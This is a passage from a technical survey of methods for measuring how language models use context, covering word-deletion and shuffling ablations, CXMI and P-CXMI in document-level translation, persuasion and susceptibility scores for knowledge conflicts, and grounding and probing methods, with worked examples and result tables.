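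They also deleted classes of words more than five tokens back. Deleting the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) raised perplexity by about 65%, while deleting the same number of words at random raised it by 17%. Deleting the function words, such as "the" and "of", raised it by about 15%, roughly as much as random deletion. Beyond 20 tokens, only deleting the content words had a sizeable effect.

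These figures can't be compared directly with those from retrained models. When a model trained on ordinary English receives a context without function words, some information is missing, but the text is also unlike anything in its training. If L_test is the loss of the ordinary model on ablated text, then

L_test − L_full = (L_ablated − L_full) + (L_test − L_ablated)

The first bracket is the usable information lost, and the second is the extra loss caused by unfamiliar input. In the earlier example, suppose the ordinary model has a loss of 2.98 on the ablated text. The ablation then appears to remove 0.8 of the gain instead of 0.3, because unfamiliarity adds 0.05 to the loss. If L_test were 3.05, the altered context would be worse for that model than no context. Khandelwal and colleagues noted that their losses would probably be lower if the model had trained on altered text, but they accepted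 this limitation because they wanted to know how a normally trained model uses its context.

O'Connor and Andreas tested models on altered context, both with and without training them on text altered in the same way. Mild shuffling within sentences hurt predictions comparatively little at mid-range in either case. Deleting classes of words hurt predictions a lot when done only at test time, but it removed little usable information when the models had trained on text with the same deletions.

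The difference also appears in MNLI, a widely used benchmark in which a model reads a pair of sentences and has to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated an earlier experiment with RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact pairs and 72.8% when they removed all nouns at test time. When they also removed the nouns from the training examples, it scored 77.7%, recovering about a third of the loss. For a large language model, however, five examples without nouns in the prompt helped no more on MNLI than five ordinary ones.

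Retraining shows how well a type of model can learn to predict text from the altered context, but not which information a particular model uses. A model trained on lists of nouns may learn to infer from them what an ordinary model gets directly from the verbs, so the good results with nouns alone don't show that ordinary models don't use verbs.

Test-time ablation shows how much a trained model's predictions depend on a feature being present. This is closer to what people usually mean by reliance, and it takes little enough compute to score single passages, but a drop in performance doesn't show that the deleted words were informative. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing every "the" from a prompt had almost no effect on question answering, while removing "a" lowered performance. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation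 and common function words consistently lowered accuracy, especially when the relevant facts were scattered across up to 4,000 tokens. The prompt-compression study speculates that a transformer may use the positions of such tokens to store intermediate results. If so, deleting a comma could remove information that the model had gathered from other words, even though the comma itself contributed almost none.

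A model's training also affects which information it relies on. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) trained models on several variants of a language and then deleted the function words at test time. Models trained on the natural variant lost the most accuracy on grammar judgements.

Removing the context altogether raises the same problem. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that training with longer contexts improves performance when useful context is available, but makes a model less robust when that context is missing. The proposed reason is that the model can rely on the context for information it would otherwise have to store in its weights. Removing the context may therefore hurt such a model more than one that learned to do without it, and so exaggerate how much the context offers.

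### Why an ablation can improve predictions

In the long-range condition, keeping only the content words of the block gave better predictions than keeping the whole block, so the measured loss of usable information was negative. O'Connor and Andreas attribute this to estimation from a finite sample, since usable information is never negative and deleting words can't add information.

Their argument needs another step, because the loss from an ablation is a difference between two amounts of usable information, and that difference can be negative even though usable information can't. The decryption example shows that transforming an input can make it more usable, and *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features extracted from text. But deleting function words is far simpler than decryption, and a transformer can come close to it by giving those words almost no attention weight.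 The best possible full-context model should therefore do at least about as well as the best content-word model. The negative result suggests that training did not find the best full-context model.

O'Connor and Andreas suggest that overfitting explains the improvement. Their model's perplexity was roughly 11% higher on new text than on its training text, a sign that it had learned details specific to the training text. A context without function words would give it less to memorise. The improvement appeared again when they trained from different random starting points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

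They also tried to exploit the effect by filling the space left by deleted words with nouns and verbs from further back. This raised usable information by 0.2% at mid-range and lowered it by 0.6% at long range. They consider this consistent with overfitting, because adding material back gave the model more to memorise. But the changes are so small that the older words may have contained no additional usable information.

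If overfitting is the cause, it affects the other percentages too. Suppose that without overfitting, the full-context model in the earlier example would have reached a loss of 2.88 instead of 2.90, and that the other two losses stayed the same. The ablation would then remove 0.05 of the 0.12 gain, or 42% instead of 30%. Training on much more text would be a good test of whether overfitting is the cause, since Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimates of usable information tends to shrink as the sample grows.

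### Word order and deletion in larger models

O'Connor and Andreas needed roughly 100 training runs, which is impractical with the largest models of 2026. Their percentages describe small transformers trained on little text by current standards. The recent studies of larger models mostly alter the context at test time, so their results include the drop in performance caused by unfamiliar input.

Word order matters over a longer range in these models than it did in the LSTM. For Llama-3.1-8B, Barenholtz found that intact word order still helped at distances approaching 1,000 tokens, compared with 50 in the 2018 study. Shuffling whole sentences hurt performance mainly within about 100 tokens, so most of the long-range benefit came from what the sentences contained rather than their order. The retrained GPT-2 models also lost little when the sentences were shuffled.

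Barenholtz also shuffled one distant stretch at a time and left all the nearer text intact. The damage per token fell roughly as d^−1.3, where d is the distance from the target, while the benefit of order in the whole context fell roughly as d^−1. The internal order of any single distant stretch therefore mattered less than one might expect from the overall curve.

Small changes in word order have little effect on a model's accuracy. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) shuffled 5% of the words in a text, moving them by at most five tokens. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on questions about research papers fell by 0.6%.

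Much more drastic shuffling can also be harmless if the task only requires finding an answer that the text already states. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the written reasoning that three models, with 32, 120 and 671 billion parameters, had produced for competition mathematics problems, then made each model answer immediately. Shuffling the lines changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. Shuffling all the words barely affected the smallest and largest models but lowered the middle one's accuracy from 91% to 62%. Masking every digit reduced the middle model's accuracy to zero.

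Chen, Liao and colleagues conclude that the models process the reasoning more like an unordered set of symbolic constraints than a sequence of steps. Part of the result has a simpler explanation, which is that the reasoning often states the final answer, sometimes several times, and a model can find a number in disordered text. Hiding only the answer lowered the middle model's accuracy from 91% to 73%. The answer to a programming problem must itself be ordered text. On these problems, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 56% to 46% when the lines were out of order and to 0.25% when the words were.

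Deleting words from a question does far more damage than deleting them from distant background text. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best model, listed as GPT-5.4, answered 90.8% of the intact questions correctly. Its score fell to 82.8% when determiners, prepositions and similar words were removed, to 41.5% when only nouns, verbs and numbers were left, and to 18.9% when only nouns and numbers were left.

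This is consistent with the good results with nouns in 2021. Cutting "Tom had 12 apples and gave 5 away" to "Tom 12 apples 5" removes the information about whether to add or subtract, and retraining can't restore it. In the Wikipedia experiment, the nouns came from distant background text, and the models could still predict from the intact recent text.

Part of the accuracy lost when text is altered at test time comes from the model shifting toward one answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items, compared with 52% on intact text. In raw accuracy, it kept 22% of its advantage over random guessing. To remove the effect of a general preference for one answer, they subtracted each answer's average score over all items. The model then kept 49% of its advantage, so about a third of the apparent loss came from a change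 in its default answer.

The result also depends on the benchmark. When the nouns were removed, the models that answered directly kept 36–72% of their advantage over guessing on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a similar benchmark whose examples people wrote to fool strong models. MNLI's second sentences often reveal the answer because their writers tended to use words like "not" and "never" in contradictions, and removing the nouns leaves those words in place.

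To check this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 168 new items in MNLI's style and 148 without its best-known cues, all from recent text that the models could not have seen in training. When they removed the nouns, all eight large language models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed the negations, the seven models they tested kept more of their advantage on the items without those cues. Much of the accuracy that models keep on MNLI without nouns therefore seems to come from how people wrote the test.

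## How much does context improve the prediction of a given text?

Retraining shows what a type of model can learn to get from its context. A simpler question is how much the context helps one trained model predict a particular text. The obvious method is to subtract the model's loss on the text with the context from its loss without it. Machine translation researchers have studied this measure closely, because many sentences contain words that nobody can translate correctly without reading the surrounding sentences.

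Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, give an example in which someone works in an amusement park and the next sentence is "It was closed for the season." German has three words for "it" (*er*, *sie* and *es*), depending on the grammatical gender of the noun. The German word for amusement park, *Vergnügungspark*, is masculine, so the right pronoun is *er*. A system that receives only the second sentence has to guess the pronoun.

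A translation model always receives the sentence it has to translate, so translation researchers use "context" only for the surrounding sentences. These can be sentences from the original text (source-side context), their translations (target-side context), or both.

### Conditional cross-mutual information

Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, named the measure conditional cross-mutual information, or CXMI. Let X be the sentence to translate, Y a human translation that serves as the reference, and C the context. Then

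CXMI(C → Y | X) = H_q(Y | X) − H_q(Y | X, C)

where H_q is the cross-entropy of the reference under the model q. They adapted it from a measure of how hard it is to translate between two languages. For that purpose Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, had compared the loss of a language model that sees only the translation with the loss of a translation model that also sees the original.

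The exact cross-entropy is a sum over every possible combination of source sentence, translation and context, weighted by its true probability p:

H_q(Y | X, C) = −Σ p(x, y, c) log q(y | x, c)

Nobody knows p, but a test set of N real sentences is a sample from it, so the average surprisal over the test set estimates the sum. The same average without the context estimates H_q(Y | X). Subtracting one from the other gives

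CXMI ≈ (1/N) Σ log [q(yₙ | xₙ, cₙ) / q(yₙ | xₙ)]

If the model's probabilities were the true ones both with and without the context, CXMI would equal the conditional mutual information I(C; Y | X). For a real model, as with the loss curves for longer contexts, CXMI also reflects any change in the model's excess loss over the true entropy. CXMI can therefore be negative, unlike conditional mutual information, which means that the model predicts the reference better without the context. This happens when the context raises the excess loss by more than the information it provides.

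### One model for both conditions

The definition of CXMI allows the two losses to come from different models, one that uses context and one that doesn't. Fernandes and colleagues instead trained a single model with a randomly varying number of context sentences and used it for both losses. They advise against using two models because differences in architecture, training or random starting point would then count as effects of the context. CXMI is often only about 0.01, so even a small difference in loss between two training runs could exceed it.

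The model needs training both with and without context. Mohammed and Niculae computed CXMI for three English–German models, once with the five preceding sentences and their translations as context, and once with random tokens instead. The first model was trained only on single sentences. The second was trained with context placed before the current sentence, and the third with context read through separate encoders, the parts of a translation model that process the input.

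| Model | Correct context | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on single sentences | −2.100 | −2.980 |
| Trained with context, one encoder | +0.014 | −0.320 |
| Trained with context, separate encoders | −0.002 | −0.002 |

The first model's predictions became far worse even with the correct context, because it had not been trained on input of that form. The third model's predictions were the same whether the context was real sentences or random tokens, so it almost certainly used neither. Yet this model had the highest BLEU score, a standard measure of how closely the wording of a translation matches that of a human translation.

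Mohammed and Niculae warn against comparing the size of CXMI across models because the separate encoders give the third model a different number of parameters, which affects the probabilities it learns. They therefore interpret mainly the sign. More generally, a model may have a higher CXMI because it takes more from the context or just because it is worse at guessing without it. Suppose two models both give the right pronoun a probability of 0.60 with context, but without context one gives it 0.20 and the other 0.40. Their values are 1.58 and 0.58 bits, although their predictions with context are equally good.

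A positive CXMI doesn't necessarily show that a model used the content of the context sentences. In French, the model with separate encoders had a CXMI of +0.002 with both the correct context and random tokens. Comparing the correct context with a random one is therefore a useful check, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because random tokens are also unfamiliar input.

### What translation models gain from earlier sentences

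Fernandes and colleagues trained small transformers to translate TED talks from English into German and French, with about 200,000 sentence pairs for each language. In earlier studies, gains from context had often disappeared once the models had enough training data, so Fernandes and colleagues also trained larger models, first on 82 million German or 104 million French sentence pairs from the web and then on the talks. Some models received up to four preceding English sentences as context, and others up to four preceding sentences of the translation.

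The first context sentence brought the largest gain. Further sentences added less and less, and for the small models with source-side context, CXMI fell as the context grew. Target-side context helped slightly more than source-side. The larger models gained more from target-side context than the small ones did, but almost nothing from source-side context.

The German pronouns suggest why target-side context helps more. The English words "amusement park" don't show a grammatical gender, so a model with only source-side context has to infer which German noun the translator used. With target-side context, the noun is already in the input. Earlier sentences of the translation also show the translator's style and vocabulary, which the English text can't show.

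To check that CXMI measures context use, Fernandes and colleagues used tests in which a model must give the correct translation a higher probability than a version with a wrong word. For each item, they recorded whether the model chose correctly with the context but wrongly without it. The correlation between this yes-or-no result and the item's CXMI was about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice in French.

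These correlations are modest, and they are weaker evidence than they seem. Both quantities come from the same model's probabilities for the same correct translation, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. But a correlation near 1 would be surprising, because CXMI also counts improvements too small to change the model's choice.

### Training a model to use more context

The small gains led Fernandes and colleagues to change how they trained the model. Their method, context-aware word dropout, replaces randomly chosen words of the current source sentence with a placeholder and leaves the context intact. The model then has to rely more on the context to make up for the missing words. At test time it receives the complete sentence.

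Hiding more words during training raised CXMI, a measure of how much context improves prediction, at every context length. In one example, "It" in the English sentence "It makes life hard for us" refers to a lie. The German word for lie, *Lüge*, is feminine, so the correct pronoun is *sie*. Training with this word dropout raised the sentence's CXMI by 0.25.

A higher CXMI could also mean that the model had become worse without context, but the pronoun tests suggest that it did learn to use the context better. For small German models with one sentence of context on each side, accuracy rose from 61% to 66% when 10% of the words were hidden during training. A model without context scored 43%. For the larger models, accuracy stayed at 80%.

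The paper also reports better translations overall, but little of that improvement comes from the context. Dropout, which hides words during training, raised BLEU from 26.9 to 27.7 for the small German models with context on both sides. It also raised BLEU from 26.4 to 27.3 in models with no context, so hiding words seems to improve training for other reasons.

### Single sentences and words

An average over a test set doesn't show which words needed the context. In *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), largely the same team defined a pointwise version, P-CXMI, for single sentences and words. For the i-th word of the reference it is

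P-CXMI(i) = log [q(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁, x, c) / q(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁, x)]

The model receives the earlier words of the reference in both runs, so only the context differs. The value for a sentence is the sum of the values for its words, because the model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the words.

Take the amusement park again, and suppose a model gives these probabilities for the first word of the German sentence:

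| First word | Without the earlier sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| *es* | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| *sie* | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| *er* | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| anything else | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The reference translation uses *er*, whose P-CXMI is log₂(0.75/0.15) = 2.32 bits. If the context makes no difference to the other six tokens of "Er war für die Saison geschlossen.", the sentence's P-CXMI is also 2.32 bits, or 0.33 bits per token. If one sentence in 50 contains such a pronoun and the context never matters elsewhere, the average over the corpus is less than 0.007 bits per token. As with the loss curves, a tiny average can come from large effects on a few words.

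The measure shows a benefit from context only at the first word that reveals the relevant information. Once the French pronoun *elles* has appeared, for example, the model no longer needs the earlier sentence to predict that a later participle will be feminine.

The team computed P-CXMI on TED talks translated from English into 14 languages, with up to three preceding sentences of the translation as context. They first looked at averages for each part of speech, then at the words with the highest averages, and finally at single occurrences with very high values. Second-person singular pronouns averaged 0.226 in German, 0.357 in French and 0.412 in Russian, while the average for all German tokens was 0.005. Context helps here because earlier sentences often show whether the speakers are on familiar terms, which English "you" doesn't.

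This search found categories less obvious than pronouns. English has one simple past tense where Spanish has several forms, and the right one depends on the surrounding narrative. Another category is ellipsis, as when a speaker says "I don't" after a sentence about what other people know. The English leaves out the verb "know", but a Turkish translation has to include it.

Some high values have little to do with meaning. Punctuation marks averaged 0.353 in Japanese, six times the average for all Japanese tokens, presumably because the earlier sentences show how that translator punctuates. The measure should count this because it does improve prediction, but most people wouldn't call it understanding the context.

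The team then wrote rules that tag words in five categories: pronouns, formality, verb form, ellipsis and lexical cohesion (translating a recurring term the same way each time). *When Does Translation Require Context?* reports higher P-CXMI for tagged words overall, though in Korean and Chinese the untagged words averaged higher. Words tagged for lexical cohesion averaged close to zero in most languages. The rule requires at least three earlier occurrences in the document, and a model's three sentences of context may not include any of them.

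A high P-CXMI on the reference translation also doesn't guarantee a better translation. Japanese had one of the highest corpus averages, but when the team trained separate models to translate with and without context, its BLEU score fell from 7.1 without context to 6.0 when the context contained human translations of the earlier sentences, and to 4.5 when it contained the model's own. P-CXMI is computed with the correct words supplied up to each point, while a model that translates by itself has to continue from its own mistakes.

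Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, compared P-CXMI with human judgements about which French words depend on context. P-CXMI agreed well with the annotators on sentences that the model translated correctly only with context, but less well on the full test sets, especially for words with several possible meanings.

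The lower agreement isn't necessarily a fault in the measure. Sarti and colleagues' larger bilingual model got 83% of the pronoun examples right, but only 58% because of the context. It would have got the other 25% right anyway, often because it defaults to the masculine. A person would say those pronouns need context, but P-CXMI can correctly show that the model didn't use it.

### Words that need context in human translations

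Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Need Context?*, look for context-dependent words without using a translation model's probabilities. They run human translations through a word aligner, a program that links each word to its counterpart in the other language. They then place a neighbouring sentence in front of the source sentence, run the aligner again and count how many links each source word has lost. They expect a word to lose links if the context helps to determine its translation.

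In German–English talks, pronouns lost 13.4% of their links when the preceding sentence was added, while proper nouns lost 2%. This matches the P-CXMI results, but pronouns also lost 8.5% of their links when a random sentence from the collection was added. From English to Hindi, pronouns lost 11.5% whether the added sentence was the preceding one, the following one or a random one.

Most of the effect therefore can't come from relevant context. Pronouns are so common that an added sentence often contains another "he" or "it" for the aligner to link to, while a particular name rarely recurs. The remaining difference of about five percentage points between real and random sentences in German–English may reflect context, but the Hindi results show no such difference. The method also doesn't measure what any translation model relies on.

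### Context in larger language models

Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, tested nine language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, comparing translation quality instead of computing CXMI. The best model, EuroLLM-9B, scored 86.3 for English–German on COMET, an automatic quality rating, when given the correct context. It scored 85.7 with sentences from an unrelated document and 85.8 with no context. They describe all the models as robust to random context, but Llama-2 7B's score fell from 81.2 to 42.6 with random tokens under one of the two prompt formats.

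All nine models translated better overall than a small transformer trained on TED talks with context, but were worse at German pronouns. In their own translations, the best of them produced the right pronoun 36% of the time, compared with 56% for the small transformer. When Mohammed and Niculae replaced the noun in the context with one of another gender, the best model's accuracy fell only to 30%. A model that chose its pronouns mainly by that noun should have changed them far more often. The nine models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

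### When the context misleads the model

CXMI is positive only when the context makes the reference more likely. If the context leads a model to a wrong answer, the reference becomes less likely and the value is negative, even if the model relied heavily on the context.

Sarti and colleagues found a case where context made a translation worse. In an English passage, a mob of market women forces a king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and the next sentence, which describes the journey, begins with "they". Without context, the model correctly translated "they" as *ils*, the French pronoun for a mixed group. With context, it chose the feminine *elles*, and the researchers traced this choice to the phrase about the market women.

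Suppose the context lowered the probability of *ils* from 0.70 to 0.30 and raised that of *elles* from 0.25 to 0.65. The P-CXMI of the reference word *ils* is then log₂(0.30/0.70) = −1.22 bits. The same formula applied to *elles*, the word the model wrote, gives log₂(0.65/0.25) = +1.38 bits. Both values describe the same change in the prediction, but the first measures how much the context helped the model predict the correct word, and the second measures how much it favored the word the model wrote.

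This is one reason Sarti and colleagues score the model's own output. The KL divergence between the two predicted distributions doesn't depend on choosing a word, and in their tests it matched the human annotations at least as well as P-CXMI did.

Helpful and misleading contexts can also cancel out in an average over a whole test set. If the context adds 1.22 bits to one pronoun and takes 1.22 bits from another, their average is zero, the same as for a model that ignores its context. Researchers can distinguish these two cases by checking the values for single words.

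## Does an answer come from the context or from training?

A model can usually name Ljubljana as the capital of Slovenia without any context, because it learned the fact in training. Researchers call such knowledge parametric, since it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the context also names Ljubljana, researchers can't tell from a correct answer alone whether the model used the context or its parametric knowledge.

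Researchers usually test this by making the context contradict the training data. They put a false sentence such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before the question and record whether the model answers "Oz" or "Ljubljana". In 2021 Longpre and colleagues summarised such tests with the memorization ratio, which is the share of cases in which the model keeps its original answer, out of those in which it gives either of the two. A low ratio can mean that the model readily follows the context, or that it never knew the fact. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) therefore also measures how often each model recalls the facts when nothing contradicts them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests also don't show which parts of the context influenced the answer.

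The ratio changes only when the top answer changes. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a context that lowers the probability of an answer from 95% to 51%. The ratio stays the same, even though the model is now almost undecided.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two measures that use the whole distribution over answers. The persuasion score of a context c, for a question q, is a KL divergence:

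ψ(c, q) = D(p(A | c, q) ‖ p(A | q))

Here p(A | c, q) is the model's distribution over answers when it receives that context. The baseline p(A | q) is the average of these distributions over all the contexts the model might have received, each weighted by its probability p(c). The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score:

χ(q) = Σ p(c) ψ(c, q) = I(C; A | q)

Susceptibility is therefore the mutual information between the context and the answer for a fixed question. It is 0 if the model gives the same distribution for every context. It reaches its maximum, the entropy of the baseline, if the model puts all its probability on a single answer in each context.

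Suppose a yes-or-no question has two equally likely contexts. The model says "yes" with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.3 after the second, so the baseline is 0.6. The persuasion scores are

first context: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226 nats
second context: 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.184 nats

and the susceptibility is their average, 0.205 nats. Entropies give the same result, since the baseline has an entropy of 0.673 nats and the two distributions have an average entropy of 0.468.

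The most likely answer under the baseline is "yes". The first context has the higher persuasion score but leaves that answer unchanged, while the second changes it to "no". The score's name is therefore a little misleading, because it measures how far the distribution moves, which can be toward greater confidence in the same answer.

### The baseline

People often describe the persuasion score as a comparison of the model's answers before and after it receives the context, as Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, do. Taken literally, that description replaces the baseline with the model's answer to the question alone. Call that distribution r. The average divergence from it is

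Σ p(c) D(p(A | c, q) ‖ r) = I(C; A | q) + D(p(A | q) ‖ r)

This follows because the ratio inside the logarithm, p(a | c, q)/r(a), is the product of p(a | c, q)/p(a | q) and p(a | q)/r(a), so the logarithm splits into two terms. Averaged over contexts and answers, the first term gives the mutual information, and the second gives the divergence of the average distribution, p(a | q), from r. The divergence is zero only if r, the answer distribution without context, equals the average over contexts.

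In the example, suppose the model says "yes" with probability 0.8 when it receives only the question. Relative to this question-only baseline, the first context scores 0.037 nats and the second 0.583, which reverses their ranking. The average is 0.310, which is the susceptibility of 0.205 plus an extra 0.105.

The extra term measures any effect that all contexts have in common. If every context lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.6, the susceptibility would be zero, although adding a context changed the answer. Such shared effects occur. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which six models, given an added passage, did not use answers they had learned in training in over 60% of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant. The answer without context is the right baseline for testing whether adding text matters,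 while the average over contexts is the right baseline for testing whether the choice of text matters.

### Which contexts move which answers

Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as "capital" and "highest point", from YAGO, a database of facts. For each relation, they chose 50 real entities (people, places and other things to ask about) and had GPT-4 invent 50 more. They filled in templates to make 600 contexts per relation. A third stated an answer plainly, a third added a word like "definitely", and a third denied the answer. The questions were either open ("What is the capital of Slovenia?") or closed ("Is Ljubljana the capital of Slovenia?"), with two wordings of each.

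They tested six models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They weighted all 600 contexts equally. They used each model's next-token distribution instead of a distribution over full answers, which takes much less computation but can't distinguish two answers that begin with the same token.

Contexts that mention the entity in the question were more persuasive than contexts about other entities. The difference was statistically significant for 95–100% of open question types and 83–100% of closed ones, depending on the model. Adding "definitely" made a context more persuasive for most closed questions but few open ones. The effect of "definitely" may not extend far beyond templates, because *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that Hagström and colleagues found almost no correlation between assertive wording and context use in real documents.

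Context should change a model's answers less when the model has learned more about the subject in training, and the results partly support this. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, susceptibility was significantly lower for real entities than for invented ones in 73 of 122 open question types and 61 of 122 closed ones. The smallest model showed no significant difference for any type, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real entities. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was only −0.23. High scores were uncommon among frequent pairs, but rare pairs had a mix of high and low scores.

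Du and colleagues checked the persuasion score against the 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers. Contexts should score higher when the model gives the answer in the context than when it doesn't. Their scores were significantly higher for 59% of open question types but only 34% of closed ones.

The worked example suggests one reason for the poor result on closed questions. The original answer to every closed question was "yes", so a context that made the model more confident in "yes" could get a high score without changing the answer. Du and colleagues suspect that associations between words also contribute, such as between "not" in the context and "no" in the answer.

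Nguyen and colleagues designed the targeted persuasion score to account for direction. In its simplest form, it is the probability of a chosen answer with the context minus its probability without it. If the target is "no" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 without context, the first context in the example scores −0.1 and the second +0.5. A more general form uses the Wasserstein distance, the minimum amount of probability, weighted by how far it moves, needed to turn one distribution into another. The researcher sets the distances between answers, so that a movie rating of 7 can count as closer to 9 than a rating of 3 does.

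They used this version on movie ratings from four Qwen 2.5 models, with nine positive reviews and one negative review as context. The negative review changed the predicted distribution more when it came first or last than in the middle. The models' top answers didn't show this pattern.

### A faster estimate and its limits

Estimating susceptibility from 600 contexts takes 600 runs of the model for every question. Liu and colleagues replaced the sampling with a calculation that needs no contexts at all. They treat the input as a list of numbers θ, the vectors of its tokens, and treat adding a context as a displacement δ of those numbers. For small displacements,

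D(p_{θ+δ} ‖ p_θ) ≈ ½ δᵀ J δ

where J is the Fisher information matrix. Its entries come from the gradients of each answer's log probability with respect to θ, so they are large if a slight change in the input would change the answer distribution a lot. Liu and colleagues then assume that displacements average zero, are independent of each other and have the same variance in every direction. The average of the right-hand side is then half the trace of J, the sum of the entries on its diagonal. They drop the constant and call the trace the Fisher susceptibility:

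χ*(q) = Tr J(θ_q)

This estimate took 20 minutes for Llama-3-8B on 48,800 questions, compared with 10 hours for sampling 128 contexts per question. It was 70 times faster than sampling 256 contexts. Across 14 models, the rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.37 to 0.78 for open questions and from 0.18 to 0.47 for closed ones.

Fisher susceptibility, the fast estimate, was about the same for real and invented entities, although sampling showed a small, consistent effect of familiarity in the same models. Liu and colleagues say their assumptions may be at fault, which seems likely. The estimate assumes a small displacement, and a whole sentence of context is not small. It treats all directions alike, regardless of what the contexts contain. The expansion also starts from the question alone, so it approximates the divergence from the answer without context, a quantity that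 includes the extra term above.

A less obvious problem with the sampled estimate is that much of the measured susceptibility can come from contexts that don't mention the entity in the question. For the Pythia and GPT-2 models, Liu and colleagues sampled 256 contexts per question, and only 8 of them mentioned the entity. A context with a weight of 1/256 can't score above ln 256, or 5.5 nats, because its own distribution makes up at least 1/256 of the baseline. The 8 relevant contexts can add at most 0.17 nats to the susceptibility. These models averaged between 0.51 and 0.62 nats on open questions, so roughly two thirds or more must come from sentences about other entities. Perhaps the models copy the wrong country's capital from such a sentence. In Du and colleagues' experiments, even fewer of the contexts were relevant, at 1%.

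Susceptibility also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average sampled susceptibility of 0.27 when the prompt was a question and 1.05 when it was a sentence to complete. A susceptibility score therefore describes a model's response to one wording and one set of contexts, and is only weak evidence of how firmly the model learned a fact.

### Contextual grounding in longer answers

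These scores need a short list of possible answers. For longer text, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, developed a framework called CoPE, which looks only at what the model writes. It splits the context and the response into atomic sentences, each stating a single fact. A second model then estimates whether the context entails each sentence of the response, meaning that the sentence must be true if the context is. The contextual knowledge score is the percentage of the n response sentences that pass:

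CK = 100 × (number of sentences entailed by the context) / n

CoPE counts everything else as parametric knowledge. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this can include made-up content and new inferences from the context, as well as facts learned in training.

Tao and colleagues gave six models up to 50 sentences from Wikipedia articles in English, Spanish or Danish, and asked each model to describe the topic using that information. In the published version of their paper, around 50 to 76% of the output was grounded in the context. But the models had probably seen the same articles in training, so a sentence that matches the context could still have come from memory.

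Tao and colleagues ran a test on 20 topics that helps distinguish answers taken from the context from those learned in training. They swapped the names of people and places in the context so that every sentence was false. A model that repeats the false names is very unlikely to have learned them in training.

| Model | CK with true context | CK with false context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 69.4 |
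| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.1 | 68.3 |
| o3 | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 55.3 | 52.9 |

The scores fell by only 2 to 11 points. If the classifier detects the swapped names, most of the grounded sentences in these answers came from the context. The result for true contexts is less certain, because a model may rely more on its memory when it agrees with the context.

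The last two models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Tao and colleagues conclude that such models use the context less. The lower scores could also mean that these models draw more conclusions of their own from the context, because CoPE counts a conclusion as parametric unless the context strictly entails it.

All six models used more of the first quarter of the context than of the last, a pattern Tao and colleagues call "lost in the later". Encyclopedia articles tend to put the important facts first, so they shuffled the sentences. The pattern changed by only about 5%, which suggests that position itself matters. It weakened when prompts told the model to use only the context and to draw on all parts of it evenly.

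### Probes for the source of an answer

Researchers can also look for the source of an answer in the model's internal vectors. A probe is a small classifier they train to predict a property from those vectors, usually with a weighted sum. To train one to distinguish context from memory, they need examples in which they already know where the answer came from.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, used Wikipedia passages to build examples in which a correct answer had a known source, either the context or the model's memory. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first asking each one about a name from a passage without showing it the passage. If the model knew the name, they deleted every mention of it from the passage, so that the model could produce it only from memory; otherwise they left it in, so that the model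 had to read it from the context. Each passage ended with a cue to complete, such as "The ... is called". This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model, and the context never needed to contradict the model's memory.

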